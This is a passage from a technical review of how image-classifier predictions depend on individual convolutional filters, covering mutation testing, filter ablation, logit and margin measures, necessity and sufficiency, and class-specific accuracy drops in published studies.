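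Testers treat equivalent mutants as a nuisance, but here a proof of equivalence would be useful because it would show that no prediction on any image depends on the filter. Usually there is no such proof, and the mutant may have survived only because the filter was not active on the test images. In the shop example, free delivery hid the change from plus to minus in the same way. More varied images might kill the mutant.

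The filter may also have affected the logits without changing any label. The mutant would then survive a comparison of labels but not of logits. Labels can also stay the same because other filters supply much the same information.

Since proofs are rare, testers use a practical substitute. *muPRL* (2024), which describes a tool for testing agents that learn by trial and error, calls a mutant "likely-equivalent" if the training data cannot distinguish it from the original. This is a sensible rule for deciding which mutants to leave out of a score, but as evidence about a filter, it covers only images like those in the training data.

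Kim and colleagues accidentally produced some equivalent mutants. The layer-removal operator in DeepMutation++, a successor to DeepMutation, can only remove layers whose input and output have the same shape. In their MNIST network, these were dropout layers, which randomly turn off units during training and do nothing afterwards. Removing them produced mutants that made the same predictions as the original network on every image.

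### Detecting adversarial images

In *Adversarial Sample Detection for Deep Neural Network through Model Mutation Testing*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2018) read the grid by column to detect adversarial images, which an attacker has altered slightly to make the network misclassify them. They expected most of these images to lie just across the boundary between two classes, since attackers try to change as little as possible. A small change to the network moves the boundary, so it should change the label of an adversarial image more often than that of a normal one.

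They used a LeNet trained on MNIST and a GoogLeNet trained on CIFAR-10. For each operator and setting, they made 500 mutants, keeping only those with at least 90% of the original network's accuracy. They didn't use Neuron Effect Blocking. Neuron Activation Inverse, which flips signs, worked best. The table shows the average percentage of its mutants that changed an image's label, with 5% of neurons altered for MNIST and 0.5% for CIFAR-10.

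| Images | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, correctly classified | 3.9% | 5.1% |
| Ordinary test images that the network got wrong | 32.5% | 32.2% |
| Adversarial, five kinds of attack | 27.7% to 59.1% | 21.7% to 47.8% |

Their detector runs an image through one mutant after another until it has enough evidence to call the image normal or suspicious. It caught 96.4% of the adversarial and misclassified images on MNIST, using 74 mutants on average, and 90.6% on CIFAR-10, using 86. But it also flagged 10.3% of normal MNIST images and 26% of normal CIFAR-10 images. If ten in every thousand CIFAR-10 images were adversarial, it would catch about nine of them and raise about 257 false alarms. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more attacks. None of the attacks was designed to evade this detector. An attacker who knew about it could try pushing the image further past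 the decision boundary.

These results also matter for anyone freezing filters one at a time. If an image is close to a decision boundary, many unrelated changes to the network will change its label, so a label change after freezing one filter is weak evidence that the prediction depends especially on that filter. The evidence would be much stronger if freezing each of the other filters left the label unchanged.

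### Are network mutants realistic?

Grading test images with mutants makes sense only if a test set that can expose artificial faults can also expose real ones, an assumption stated in *Empirical Evaluation of DL Mutation Operators* (2019). Panichella and Liem doubt that this assumption holds for neural networks. They compare training to a style of programming in which the tests come first and the programmer revises the code until it passes them. In this comparison, the training data are the tests, the training algorithm is the programmer, and the trained network is the program.

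On this view, an operator that corrupts training labels changes the tests, so using it is not mutation testing. Only operators that act on a trained network, such as Neuron Effect Blocking, clearly change the program. Some of these are unrealistic, though, because a training algorithm adjusts weights by a strict procedure and would never duplicate a layer.

The two hypotheses behind mutation testing are also hard to apply to neural networks. It isn't clear what it means for a network to be nearly correct, since a perfect fit to the training data is usually a sign of overfitting. It is equally unclear what counts as a small change, because retraining a network on the same data can alter it a great deal without any mutation, and the effect of changing a single neuron depends heavily on which neuron it is. Panichella and Liem add that developers tend to replace a network rather than revise it,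 so it may be more sensible to test its behaviour without looking inside.

In 2018, Ma and colleagues partly answered the realism objection by saying that their operators were meant to measure the quality of tests, not to simulate human mistakes. That is fair, but it leaves open whether a good score means that the tests would catch real faults. DeepCrime, a tool from 2021, addresses the objection more directly because its operators are based on surveys of faults that developers had made. But it has to retrain the network for each mutant, and several of its operators alter the training data, which Panichella and Liem would regard as changing the tests.

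Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski (2025), in *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning*, finally compared mutants with real faults, using 86 faults from four public collections. They trained each network five times. For each test input $t$, they recorded how often the mutant got it wrong when the original got it right, $p_M(t)$, and did the same for the real fault, $p_F(t)$. Their measure of coupling is

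$$\frac{\sum_t \min\bigl(p_M(t),\, p_F(t)\bigr)}{\sum_t p_M(t)}$$

A value of 1 means that every input that kills the mutant exposes the real fault at least as often. DeepCrime's retrained mutants were significantly better coupled to real faults than the mutants DeepMutation++ made from trained networks. Neuron Effect Blocking ranked first among the operators for trained networks, with a median of about 0.50, while the best retraining operators had medians of about 0.60.

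That is a respectable result for something so crude, but the measure is generous. If a real fault makes the network fail on every input, any mutant will score 1. Ahmed and colleagues also used a stricter measure, which penalises inputs that expose the fault but not the mutant. Every operator for trained networks had a median below 0.20 on that measure.

Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski (2026) tried to produce realistic mutants without retraining. In *TensorMutation*, they trained a second network to predict how a fault in training would have changed the weights, then applied the predicted changes directly. They worked with fully connected networks, not convolutional ones. On 12 real faults, their mutants behaved significantly more like the faults than those from DeepMutation++, but did not do significantly better than random changes of the same overall size. Twelve faults may be too few to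 show a difference, or much of the resemblance may have come from the size of the change.

The dispute over realism is a serious problem for using frozen filters to grade test images, but it matters much less for finding out what a prediction relies on. For that purpose, a frozen filter doesn't have to resemble a mistake anyone would make.

### The cost of testing many mutants

Mutants made from a trained network take much less time to analyze than retrained ones. *TensorMutation* cites a comparison on LeNet-5 and MNIST in which the analysis took less than 49 minutes with DeepMutation++ and more than 123 hours with DeepCrime. But testing many mutants can still take a lot of computation. VGG-16 has 4,224 convolutional filters, so freezing each one in turn and testing it on 10,000 images would take about 42 million runs of the network.

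Grouping similar neurons or mutants can save testing time. Lyons and Ghanbari tried both on eight small networks. When they clustered neurons with similar weights and mutated each cluster as a unit, testing took 70% less time, but the mutation scores came out 27% too high on average because each mutant was more heavily damaged. When they clustered the mutants and tested one from each cluster, they saved 35% of the time with an average error of 2%. That average understates the typical error because errors in opposite directions partly cancelled out.

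In *Using Fourier Analysis and Mutant Clustering to Accelerate DNN Mutation Testing*, Ghanbari and Tavakkol (2025) group mutants by behaviour instead of by weights. They run every mutant on a tiny sample of the test images, perhaps 0.1%, and use a Fourier transform to turn each output into a list of frequencies and their strengths. Mutants with similar lists go into the same cluster, and one mutant from each cluster gets the full test. This saved 28% of the time with an average error of 0.7%.

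Clustering may be good enough for estimating an overall score, but it's a poor fit for questions about a particular filter. If the filter's mutant isn't the one chosen for testing, it is assigned the result of another mutant in its cluster. If the tool freezes a cluster of filters together, the result doesn't show the effect of freezing only one of them.

Ghanbari and colleagues' tool, Mure, saves time without approximation. Freezing a filter can't affect the layers before it, so Mure runs those layers once on the original network, stores their outputs and reuses them for every mutant with the same early layers. If $n$ mutants share early layers that take time $P$ to run, this saves $(n-1)P$, minus the time spent storing and retrieving the outputs. In networks with shortcuts, Mure also stores any earlier outputs that the later layers use.

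Mure provably gives the same results as running each mutant in full. Across seven networks, it cut testing time by 45% on average, and by 76% for a small ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. Someone freezing each of the 512 filters in VGG-16's last convolutional layer in turn would need to run the twelve earlier convolutional layers only once per image.

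## When a single prediction depends on a filter

A prediction for one image depends on a filter if freezing the filter changes the output for that image. To put a number on this, run the network twice on the same image, once intact and once with the filter frozen, and subtract. For filter $k$, image $x$ and some measure of output $f$, such as the logit of the predicted class, the dependence is

$$D_k(x) = f(x) - f\bigl(x \mid do(a_k = c_k)\bigr)$$

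A positive result means that the filter's activity raised the output, and a negative result means that it lowered it.

The *do* notation comes from Judea Pearl's theory of causation. *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (2012) explains that it simulates a physical intervention by deleting the function that normally produces a variable, replacing it with a constant, and keeping the rest of the model unchanged. Freezing a filter intervenes on its feature map in the same way.

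The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) stresses that setting a variable is different from observing it. When Bau and colleagues' airplane detector is inactive, the network will probably label few photographs "airfield", but perhaps only because few of them show airfields. Setting the detector's output to zero on a photograph of an airfield doesn't change the photograph, so any change in the network's output is due to the detector.

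A trained network gives the same output every time it runs on the same image, so the difference is exact. But it can change with the image, the replacement value $c_k$ or the measure $f$.

### Logits, probabilities and labels

Suppose an image gets logits of 4 for "cat", 2 for "dog" and 1 for "car", and freezing a filter lowers the cat logit by 1.5. The probability of "cat" falls from 0.844 to 0.547. If the logits had been 10, 2 and 1, the same loss would have lowered the probability only from 0.9995 to 0.9979. The filter matters equally to the two predictions if we measure the change in the logit, but almost 190 times as much to the first if we measure the change in probability. It matters to neither if we check only the label, which is still "cat" in both cases.

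The cat logit alone can also be misleading. Softmax uses only the differences between logits, so if freezing a filter lowers all three by 1.5, the probabilities don't change. Freezing can also change the label without affecting the cat logit, by raising the dog logit above it.

| Logits before | Logits after | Fall in cat logit | Probability of "cat" | Cat's lead over best rival | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
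| 4, 2, 1 | 2.5, 2, 1 | 1.5 | 0.844 → 0.547 | 2 → 0.5 | cat |
| 10, 2, 1 | 8.5, 2, 1 | 1.5 | 0.9995 → 0.9979 | 8 → 6.5 | cat |
| 4, 2, 1 | 2.5, 0.5, −0.5 | 1.5 | 0.844 → 0.844 | 2 → 2 | cat |
| 4, 2, 1 | 4, 4.5, 1 | 0 | 0.844 → 0.371 | 2 → −0.5 | dog |

The lead over the best rival handles all four cases sensibly. *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (Shah, Ilyas and Mądry, 2024) uses a version called the correct-class margin, which is the logit of the correct class minus the highest logit among the others. The margin is positive when the network is right and negative when it is wrong. It ignores every rival except the strongest, but it is probably the best single choice for measuring how close a prediction came to changing.

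Probability also can't fall below zero, which hides the size of large effects. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) gives an example from a transformer (the kind of network behind language models) that was solving number puzzles. On boards where two cells each had only one possible digit, ablating the neurons tied to one cell lowered the correct digit's logit by 11.4 and its probability by 0.59. The model had split its probability roughly evenly between the two cells, so this drop brought the digit's probability close to zero. A fall of 5 in the logit would have lowered the probability almost as much.

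That experiment also had a good control in the logit for the other cell, which rose by only 0.66 in the same run. If the ablation had simply disrupted the network, it would probably have damaged both logits.

### Necessity and sufficiency

Often several filters support a prediction together, so it helps to have definitions that apply to sets. Let $F$ be all the filters under study, $S$ some of them, and $y(x)$ the label that the intact network gives to image $x$. With zero as the replacement value, $S$ is necessary for the prediction if freezing it changes the label:

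$$y\bigl(x \mid do(a_S = 0)\bigr) \neq y(x)$$

$S$ is sufficient if the label survives when everything except $S$ is frozen:

$$y\bigl(x \mid do(a_{F \setminus S} = 0)\bigr) = y(x)$$

It follows that a set is sufficient exactly when the remaining filters are not necessary.

Suppose the lead of "cat" over "dog" is $3a + 3b - 2$, where $a$ and $b$ are the activations of two filters. Both activations equal 1, so the lead is 4. Freezing either filter at 0 leaves a lead of 1, and freezing both gives −2, which changes the label. Neither filter is necessary, each is sufficient, and the pair is necessary. If the constant is −4 instead of −2, the lead starts at 2 and freezing either filter brings it to −1. Each filter is then necessary and neither is sufficient, although their weights and activations haven't changed.

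Researchers also call a component "sufficient" if activating it produces the output on an input that otherwise wouldn't produce it. This test can give a different answer from ablation. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves this for an idealised model, which isn't specific to image networks. In its example, the decision flips if the margin shifts by more than 1. Replacing any one component with its value from another input shifts the margin by 1.5, which flips the decision, but ablating any one component shifts it by only 0.5, which doesn't.

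### How many filters it takes to change a label

Dhamdhere and colleagues froze filters in a GoogLeNet until its predictions changed. To decide which to freeze first, they scored each filter by what they call conductance. They start from a black image $x'$ and move in a straight line to the real image $x$. Along the way, they track how each pixel affects the filter's activation $a$ and how that activation affects the top label's logit $F$:

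$$\mathrm{Cond}(x) = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial a}\,\frac{\partial a}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Here $\alpha$ is the position along the line, from 0 to 1. The formula gives the conductance of one activation, and a filter's conductance is the sum over its feature map. The conductances of all the filters in a layer add up to the real image's logit minus the black image's logit.

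On 100 ImageNet photographs, freezing filters in order of conductance changed the predicted label after an average of 3.7 out of 5,484 filters. Only three images needed more than ten, and the maximum was 16. Freezing the top ten filters ranked by internal influence, an earlier gradient-based score, changed the label for only five images.

The comparison with internal influence matters because there was no test with random filters. If freezing almost any ten filters would change the label, freezing the ones chosen by internal influence should have changed many more labels than it did. So conductance does find filters that matter. But ImageNet has many similar classes, including many dog breeds, and some of the changes may have been from one breed to another.

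The 3.7 filters may also not be the smallest set that changes the label. Freezing filters in another order might require fewer, and some of the frozen filters may have contributed nothing. Unfreezing each one in turn could test this by showing whether the original label returns. The result also doesn't show that a handful of filters is sufficient to produce the original label, since thousands of others were still active.

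Dhamdhere and colleagues also froze the top ten filters one at a time and compared each fall in the logit with the filter's score. The correlation was 0.79 for conductance, 0.49 for internal influence and only 0.07 for plain activation. Activation multiplied by gradient did best, at 0.92. They point out that the test favours this last method, because freezing one filter at a time is much like taking a gradient in one large step. That is a reasonable defence of conductance as a measure of importance, but someone who wants to predict the effect of freezing a single filter has reason to prefer the simpler activation-times-gradient score.

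A second network used convolutional filters to judge whether a text was positive or negative. For most inputs, freezing some of these filters raised the score and freezing others lowered it, so much of the evidence cancelled out in the final score.

### Filters with no effect on the probability

*CausAdv* (Debbi, 2024) calls a filter causal for a prediction if removing it lowers the probability of the predicted class by any amount. The fall, $P - P'$, is the filter's counterfactual information. A filter is non-causal if removing it leaves the probability unchanged or raises it.

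To detect adversarial images, Debbi computed these values for all the filters in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, using 6,000 ImageNet photographs and altered versions of them. Images altered by the basic iterative method (BIM), an attack that changes an image in many small steps, had no causal filters, so the rule "no causal filters means adversarial" detected all of them. Debbi concludes that the attack completely disrupts the causal features.

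Taken literally, this means the network made these predictions without depending on any filter in the layer, which is hard to believe. The explanation in the second row of the table above is more likely. Iterative attacks can make a network extremely confident in the wrong label. If the winning logit leads a single rival by 20, a filter that contributes 1.5 to that lead changes the winning label's probability by about seven in a billion. The 32-bit arithmetic that networks commonly use would round the probabilities with and without the filter to exactly 1, so the filter would count as non-causal.

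Debbi doesn't report the logits, so this explanation isn't certain, but two other results fit it. PGD, a related attack, left causal filters in place at first, but nearly all the values fell to zero when Debbi doubled the permitted change to each pixel. Images from FGSM, a one-step attack, still had some causal filters, although the attack had made many causal filters non-causal and vice versa. Debbi notes that the untargeted FGSM images had notably low prediction probabilities, so those probabilities had plenty of room to fall. Measuring the margin instead would settle the question. If the explanation is right, the detector may still work well, but only because extreme confidence is a useful warning sign.

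### Whether the same filters matter for other images

Debbi also compared images within a class, using the image the network classified most confidently as the class's prototype. If predictions of the same class depend on the same filters, an image's list of 512 values should resemble its prototype's. For 4,211 of the 6,000 unaltered photographs, the predicted class was among the five whose prototypes matched best, out of 1,000 classes. That is far better than chance, but the other 30% of photographs matched the prototypes of at least five other classes more closely.

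*Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* (2026) tested this by ranking channels on one photograph of a Birman cat and ablating them on others. The ranking measured how strongly each channel's reconstruction of the image was concentrated on the tail. With 70% of the channels ablated, the class probability on the Birman test images was 0.61 when the tail channels were ablated first, 0.88 when they were ablated last, and 0.83 when the order was random. The ranking from one photograph therefore applied to others of the same breed, although the network still recognised the cats fairly well without most of the channels.

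### Intervening on a model of the network

Narendra, Sankaran and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Deep Learning Models using Causal Inference*, ranked filters by what would happen if each were set to zero. They describe this as an intervention, but they didn't rank the filters by freezing them in the network. They built a simplified model of the network and intervened on that:

1. Replace each feature map with a single number, the square root of the sum of its squared activations.
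2. Randomly zero 10% of the filters in a layer of the real network and record how the later layers respond, so that the data include some interventions.
3. Fit an equation that predicts each filter's number from those in the layer before.
4. Set one filter's number to zero in the fitted equations and see how much their accuracy falls.

The method alters the real network only in step 2, to make training data. Although one passage reads "we actually perform the intervention", the formula that follows it averages over the fitted model, and the ranking uses the fitted model's accuracy.

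The ranking is therefore only as good as the fit. On CIFAR-10, the equations for VGG-19 were 90.2% accurate, close to the network's 91%. The equations for a 32-layer ResNet were 72.7% accurate, against the network's 92.4%, and those for LeNet were 83.0% accurate, against 70.6%. Because the LeNet equations were right much more often than the network, they can't be reproducing all of its mistakes. Even equal accuracy wouldn't show that the equations and the network depend on the same filters. To check that, Narendra and colleagues needed to freeze some filters in the real network and compare the effect with what the equations predicted, but they report no such test.

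They wanted to avoid the cost of retraining the network after each removal. Freezing without retraining avoids it too, and needs no substitute model.

Shah and colleagues also fit a simple model, but they train and test it on what happens when they ablate filters in the real network. For a 50-layer ResNet with 22,720 filters, they zero the weights of a random 5% of filters, record the correct-class margin for one image, and repeat this 100,000 times. They then fit a score $w_i$ for each filter and a constant $b$ so that

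$$\text{margin} \approx b + \sum_{i\ \text{not ablated}} w_i$$

The test of the scores was to ablate new random sets of filters and check how well the summed scores predicted the margins. The predictions correlated strongly with the actual results, more strongly than predictions from freezing filters one at a time. This is surprising because the formula assumes that the filters' effects add up, and there is no obvious reason they should in a deep network.

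Each $w_i$ is a filter's average effect while about a twentieth of the other filters are also disabled, so the scores don't quite measure the dependence defined at the start of this section, which is a filter's effect in the intact network. Freezing each of the 22,720 filters once, on its own, would measure that effect exactly and take 22,720 runs per image instead of 100,000. The fitted scores are more useful for predicting what happens when many filters are disabled at once.

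### Freezing filters and amplifying them

Chouman, Sasaki and colleagues (2026), in *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested both necessity and sufficiency. They built a system that stores statistics about each part of a network and lets users search them in ordinary language, for example to find the filters associated with dogs. One of their networks was small, with 224 filters in three convolutional layers, and was trained on CIFAR-10 to 84.7% accuracy.

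For the necessity test, they took images of each class that the network classified correctly and froze the eight filters their system retrieved for that class. Accuracy on these images fell from 100% to 61.7%. Freezing eight random filters lowered it by only 3.6 percentage points. (Their text gives 100 images per class and a table gives 1,000. The table must be wrong if these were test images, because CIFAR-10 has only 1,000 test images per class and the network misclassified some of them.)

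Every image was classified correctly at the start, so accuracy could only fall, which is why the comparison with random filters matters. That comparison is quite convincing. The gap between retrieved and random filters was 11.2 points with three filters, 25.3 with five and 34.7 with eight, and it was large for every class except deer, where it was 4.7 points. But the eight filters were necessary for only about 38% of the individual predictions. The other 62% of images kept their label without them, perhaps because other filters served as backups.

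To test sufficiency, Chouman and colleagues took an image of one class, retrieved eight filters associated with a different target class, and multiplied those filters' activations by 30, 50 or 70. They counted a trial as a success if the predicted label switched to the target class and that class's probability rose by more than 0.1. This happened in 76.3% of 270 trials, compared with 6.7% for random filters.

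Multiplying a filter's activation by 50 is such a large change that almost any filter that favours the target even slightly could pass the test. Suppose a filter adds just 0.1 to the target's logit relative to the current label's, and the target is 4 behind. If the later layers respond roughly in proportion, multiplying the activation by any number above 41 will flip the label. The success rate depended heavily on the multiplier, rising from 44% at 10 to about 80% at 70 and above. Even multiplying by 10 puts the activation well outside what most images would produce.

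The random comparison is also weaker than it looks, because amplifying random filters could easily change the label to a class other than the target, which wouldn't count as a success. With nine wrong classes, a method that always changed the label to a random one would produce the target class only 11% of the time. The 6.7% success rate therefore doesn't show that random amplification usually left the prediction unchanged.

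A better comparison used filters that Chouman and colleagues chose by selectivity, without requiring the target to be the class that each filter responded to most strongly. These succeeded in 58.9% of trials, and adding the requirement raised the rate to 76.3%. They added it because, when users asked to turn a dog into a cat, the system sometimes amplified filters that responded mainly to dogs and so increased the network's confidence that the image showed a dog. Filter 81 in the last convolutional layer, for example, had a selectivity score of 0.92 for dogs and 0.31 for cats.

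So the amplification results are good evidence that amplifying these filters favours the target class. They don't show that the filters are enough to produce the prediction at their normal strength. To test that, one could set them to the values they take on real images of the target class. One could also freeze all the other filters and see whether the label stays the same, which is the earlier definition of sufficiency.

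### Filters responsible for mistakes

The same approach can show which filters led a network to a wrong answer. *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks by Tagging Filters* (2021) describes a photograph of a mortarboard, the flat graduation cap, that VGG-16 labelled "academic gown" with 83.8% confidence. "Mortarboard" got 16.2%. Both objects were in the picture, and filters associated with both were active. That makes the mistake understandable, but no filters were frozen, so we don't know whether the gown filters caused it. The two probabilities imply that "academic gown" led by about 1.64 in the logits. If freezing the gown filters cut that lead by more than 1.64, the network would label the photograph correctly.

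*DeepCorrect* (2017) looks for the filters behind the errors that networks make on distorted images. It replaces a filter's output on the distorted image with its output on the clean version, rather than freezing the filter. The more this improves performance on a validation set, the higher the filter's priority for correction. The design is good because the replacement is what the filter would have produced without the distortion, but most mistakes involve images that have no clean version.

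Levin, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Where do Models go Wrong?*, studied every ImageNet validation image that a 50-layer ResNet misclassified. For each image, they measured how sensitive the loss (the quantity that training minimises) was to each filter by averaging the size of its gradient over the filter's weights. Some filters have large gradients on almost every image, so the researchers subtracted each filter's average over the validation set and divided by its standard deviation. The filters with the highest scores are unusually influential for that image.

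They then turned off the top filters for each image. Disabling about 30 corrected 12% of the mistakes, the best rate they found. Disabling the top 100 lowered confidence in the wrong label by up to 30%, compared with about 7% for random filters and almost nothing for the lowest-ranked ones. But confidence in the correct label peaked at around 20 filters and then declined, as they began to disable filters that the correct prediction also depended on. The score uses only the size of the gradient, not its sign, so a filter that pushes against the mistake can score as high as one that pushes towards it.

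Levin and colleagues conclude that the top filters are "indeed responsible for misclassification". The comparison with random filters supports this on average, but 88% of the mistakes remained. Some of the other 12% may have been borderline cases that many changes to the network could have fixed.

Their way of disabling filters adds some doubt. They set a filter's weights and batch normalization bias to zero and state that this guarantees a map of zeros. But as explained earlier, the stored mean can still leave a positive constant, so some filters may have been stuck at a value other than zero.

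A second experiment is stronger evidence that particular filters cause particular mistakes. For each misclassified image, Levin and colleagues took a single training step on that image, adjusting the weights of only the top 150 filters, about 0.6% of the total. This corrected as many of the images as adjusting the whole network. It also helped with other misclassified images that had similar filter scores, more than adjusting random filters did. But training changes what a filter computes, so a successful repair doesn't prove that freezing the filter would have changed the prediction.

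They also examined a photograph of a great white shark that the network labelled "killer whale" with 78.4% confidence, giving the correct answer only 4.1%. The pixels that most affected the ten highest-scoring filters lay on a seal and a boat. Covering the seal lowered "killer whale" to 53.5%, and covering both made "great white shark" the top label, at 43.9%. Pasting the same region into 40 other shark photographs raised the probability of "killer whale" in 39 of them, by 3.75% on average.

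This is good evidence that the seal and the boat caused the network's mistake. The evidence about the ten filters is less direct, because Levin and colleagues altered the photograph, not the filters. Freezing those filters on the original photograph would have shown whether the mistake depended on them.

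## Filters that matter to one class and not to overall accuracy

Researchers usually freeze a filter, run the network on a whole test set rather than on a single image, and report how far its accuracy falls. This measures the filter's importance over the data set, but the result can change a great deal depending on whether they average over all the images or look at each class separately.

Let $A_c$ be the intact network's accuracy on images of class $c$, and $A_c^{(k)}$ its accuracy on the same images with filter $k$ frozen. If each of the $C$ classes has the same number of test images, the fall in overall accuracy is the average of the falls for the separate classes:

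$$\Delta_k = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c}\bigl(A_c - A_c^{(k)}\bigr)$$

Suppose freezing a filter lowers accuracy on one class by 50 percentage points and leaves the other classes unchanged. On Places365, overall accuracy falls by 50/365, or 0.14 points. A filter that lowered accuracy on every class by 0.14 points would look equally important. On CIFAR-10, with ten classes, the same 50-point loss would lower overall accuracy by 5 points, which is easy to notice. A 10-point gain in one class can also cancel out a 10-point loss in another.

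### Class selectivity and overall damage

Morcos and colleagues asked whether a network depends most on the filters that respond mainly to one class. For each filter, they averaged the activations over the feature map and then over all the test images of each class. If $\mu_{\max}$ is the highest of these class averages and $\mu_{-\max}$ is the mean activation over all the other classes, the filter's class selectivity is

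$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}}$$

A filter whose activation averages 6 on cats and 2 on everything else scores (6 − 2)/(6 + 2) = 0.5. A filter active only for cats scores 1, and one equally active for every class scores 0.

The index can underrate useful filters. A fur detector in a ten-class network might average 10 on each of four furry animals and 1 on each of the other six classes. Leaving out any one of the furry classes, its mean over the remaining nine is 4, so it scores only 0.43, although it separates furry animals from the other classes very well. Morcos and colleagues acknowledge that selectivity is an imperfect measure of how much information a filter carries. They repeated their analysis with mutual information, which also picks up filters that carry information about several classes, and got similar results.

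Most of their experiments addressed the broader question of why some networks do well on new images while others just memorise the training set. They forced networks to memorise by shuffling some or all of the training labels. Then they froze randomly chosen filters one after another and plotted the accuracy on the training images. This cumulative ablation curve started near 100% and fell to chance, and it fell faster for networks trained on shuffled labels.

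They found a similar pattern among 200 networks trained on the ordinary CIFAR-10 labels. The five that did best on new images also withstood freezing better than the five that did worst. In another set of 192 networks trained with various settings, the area under the ablation curve had a rank correlation of 0.914 with test accuracy. (A rank correlation compares two orderings and runs from −1 to 1.)

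Batch normalization made networks more robust to freezing and their filters less selective, which suggested that selective filters might not be very useful. To test this, Morcos and colleagues froze filters one at a time and compared the rise in test loss with each filter's selectivity. They froze each filter at zero because freezing it at its mean did more damage.

In a fully connected network trained on MNIST, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and its importance was 0.095, so more selective units were barely more important. In an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation was −0.428, so freezing more selective filters tended to do less damage. In a 50-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet, selective filters again mattered no more than others.

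The correlation of −0.428 between a filter's selectivity and the damage from freezing it is weaker evidence against the importance of selective filters than it seems. When Morcos and colleagues looked at each layer separately, early layers accounted for most of the negative correlation, and later layers showed no relationship. Early filters mostly detect simple patterns such as edges, so they are unlikely to specialise in trucks or frogs. Pooling the layers may also have exaggerated the correlation, because selectivity rose with depth while the damage from freezing fell. Those trends would produce a negative correlation even if selectivity made no difference within any layer.

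Still, the lack of a relationship in the later layers was surprising. Researchers had spent years producing pictures of what individual filters respond to, often choosing the most selective ones. Morcos and colleagues suggested that this work might be misleading and that highly selective units might even harm a network. They noted that they had measured selectivity for classes, not for features such as fur or wheels.

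### The bed filter

Zhou and colleagues replied a few months later with the example of a filter that responds to beds, in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on Places365. Freezing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on "youth hostel" fell by 23 points and on "bedroom" by 15. Those two losses alone lower the average by 38/365, or about 0.1 points, roughly half of the total fall.

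Other filters had similar effects. Freezing one that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the "waterfall" class by 50 points and also lowered it on "fountain" and "hot spring". No single filter in the three convolutional layers they plotted lowered overall accuracy by as much as one point when frozen, but more than half of those in the last layer lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points.

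Some of those class losses could be chance, because the worst of 365 results will look bad even if freezing has no systematic effect. The test set had 200 images per class. If freezing a filter spoiled about ten correct answers in each class and fixed about ten wrong ones, all at random, the worst-hit class would still typically lose 6 or 7 points. Random changes on that scale can't explain a loss of 23 or 50 points, though, and they wouldn't explain why the worst-hit classes were the ones with beds or waterfalls in them.

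Zhou and colleagues also tested whether a filter's activations predict which class will suffer most. They trained five copies of AlexNet from different random starting points, fitted a simple classifier to the filters of three, and tested it on the filters of the other two. Given a filter's selectivity for each of the 365 classes, the classifier identified the worst-hit class 38% of the time, compared with about 0.3% for random guessing. They don't report the fairer baseline of always naming the class that is most often the worst hit. Selectivity is therefore a useful but unreliable guide to which class depends on a filter.

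The results agreed with those of Morcos and colleagues (2018) on overall accuracy, which fell less when the filters were more selective. But more selective filters did more damage to their worst-hit class. These findings are compatible, and the first follows partly from averaging over classes. A filter that serves only one class out of 365 can't lower overall accuracy by more than 0.27 points, however much that class depends on it, whereas a filter that helps every class a little can easily lower it more. *Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions* (2026) still describes the 2018 result in general terms, as showing that class selectivity poorly predicts the effect of ablating a neuron. That description is right for the drop in overall accuracy but not for the drop in the worst-hit class's accuracy.

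I don't think averaging can explain everything, however, because Morcos and colleagues also got their result on CIFAR-10.

With ten classes, if freezing a filter lowered accuracy on one class by 23 points, overall accuracy would fall by 2.3 points, so a loss of that size should have been visible. Zhou and colleagues tested only ImageNet and Places365, which have many more classes, so averaging hides much more. On CIFAR-10, other filters may have compensated for the loss of the selective ones.

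Freezing several filters together lowers a class's accuracy much more than freezing one. For each class, Zhou and colleagues froze the filter in the last convolutional layer that lowered accuracy on that class most, then the next most damaging, and so on. Freezing five filters lowered the class's accuracy by about 28 points on average, and freezing ten lowered it by more than 40, while freezing random filters made almost no difference. They don't mention using separate images to choose the filters and to measure the drops. If they used the same images for both, the drops are somewhat inflated, because some filters will have been chosen partly by luck.

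### Ski resorts and the balanced two-way test

Bau and colleagues avoided that problem in their experiments on VGG-16. They ranked the 512 filters in the last convolutional layer by how much freezing each one hurt recognition of a class in the training images. Then they froze the top filters together and measured how much recognition of that class suffered on validation images. Freezing a filter that ranked high by luck on the training images would be unlikely to hurt recognition as much on the validation images.

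They also measured accuracy differently. For "ski resort", they turned the problem into a yes-or-no question: is this a ski resort or one of the other 364 kinds of scene? Only one image in 365 shows a ski resort, so a network that always answered "no" would be right 99.7% of the time. A balanced test gives the two sides equal weight:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(\text{share of ski resorts accepted} + \text{share of other scenes rejected}\bigr)$$

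Always answering "no" now scores 50%, and so does always answering "yes".

| Filters frozen in the last convolutional layer | Balanced accuracy on "ski resort" | Accuracy over all 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important | 64.0% | not reported |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| All except the 20 most important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

These drops are larger than they look because the scale starts at 50%. If the test used the network's top label, and the network almost never labelled other scenes as ski resorts, it correctly labelled about 63% of ski resorts when intact, 28% without the four filters and 7% without the twenty.

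The last row shows whether the 20 filters are sufficient to recognize ski resorts. With the other 492 filters frozen, the network could hardly classify scenes in general, but it still told ski resorts from other scenes almost as well as before. It can't have done this by labelling everything a ski resort, since that would have scored 50%. The 20 filters are not enough by themselves, because they still relied on the twelve intact convolutional layers before them.

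Bau and colleagues repeated the ski resort experiment for all 365 classes and found a similar pattern. On average, freezing the top 20 filters for a class lowered its balanced accuracy to 53.0%, while freezing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 points.

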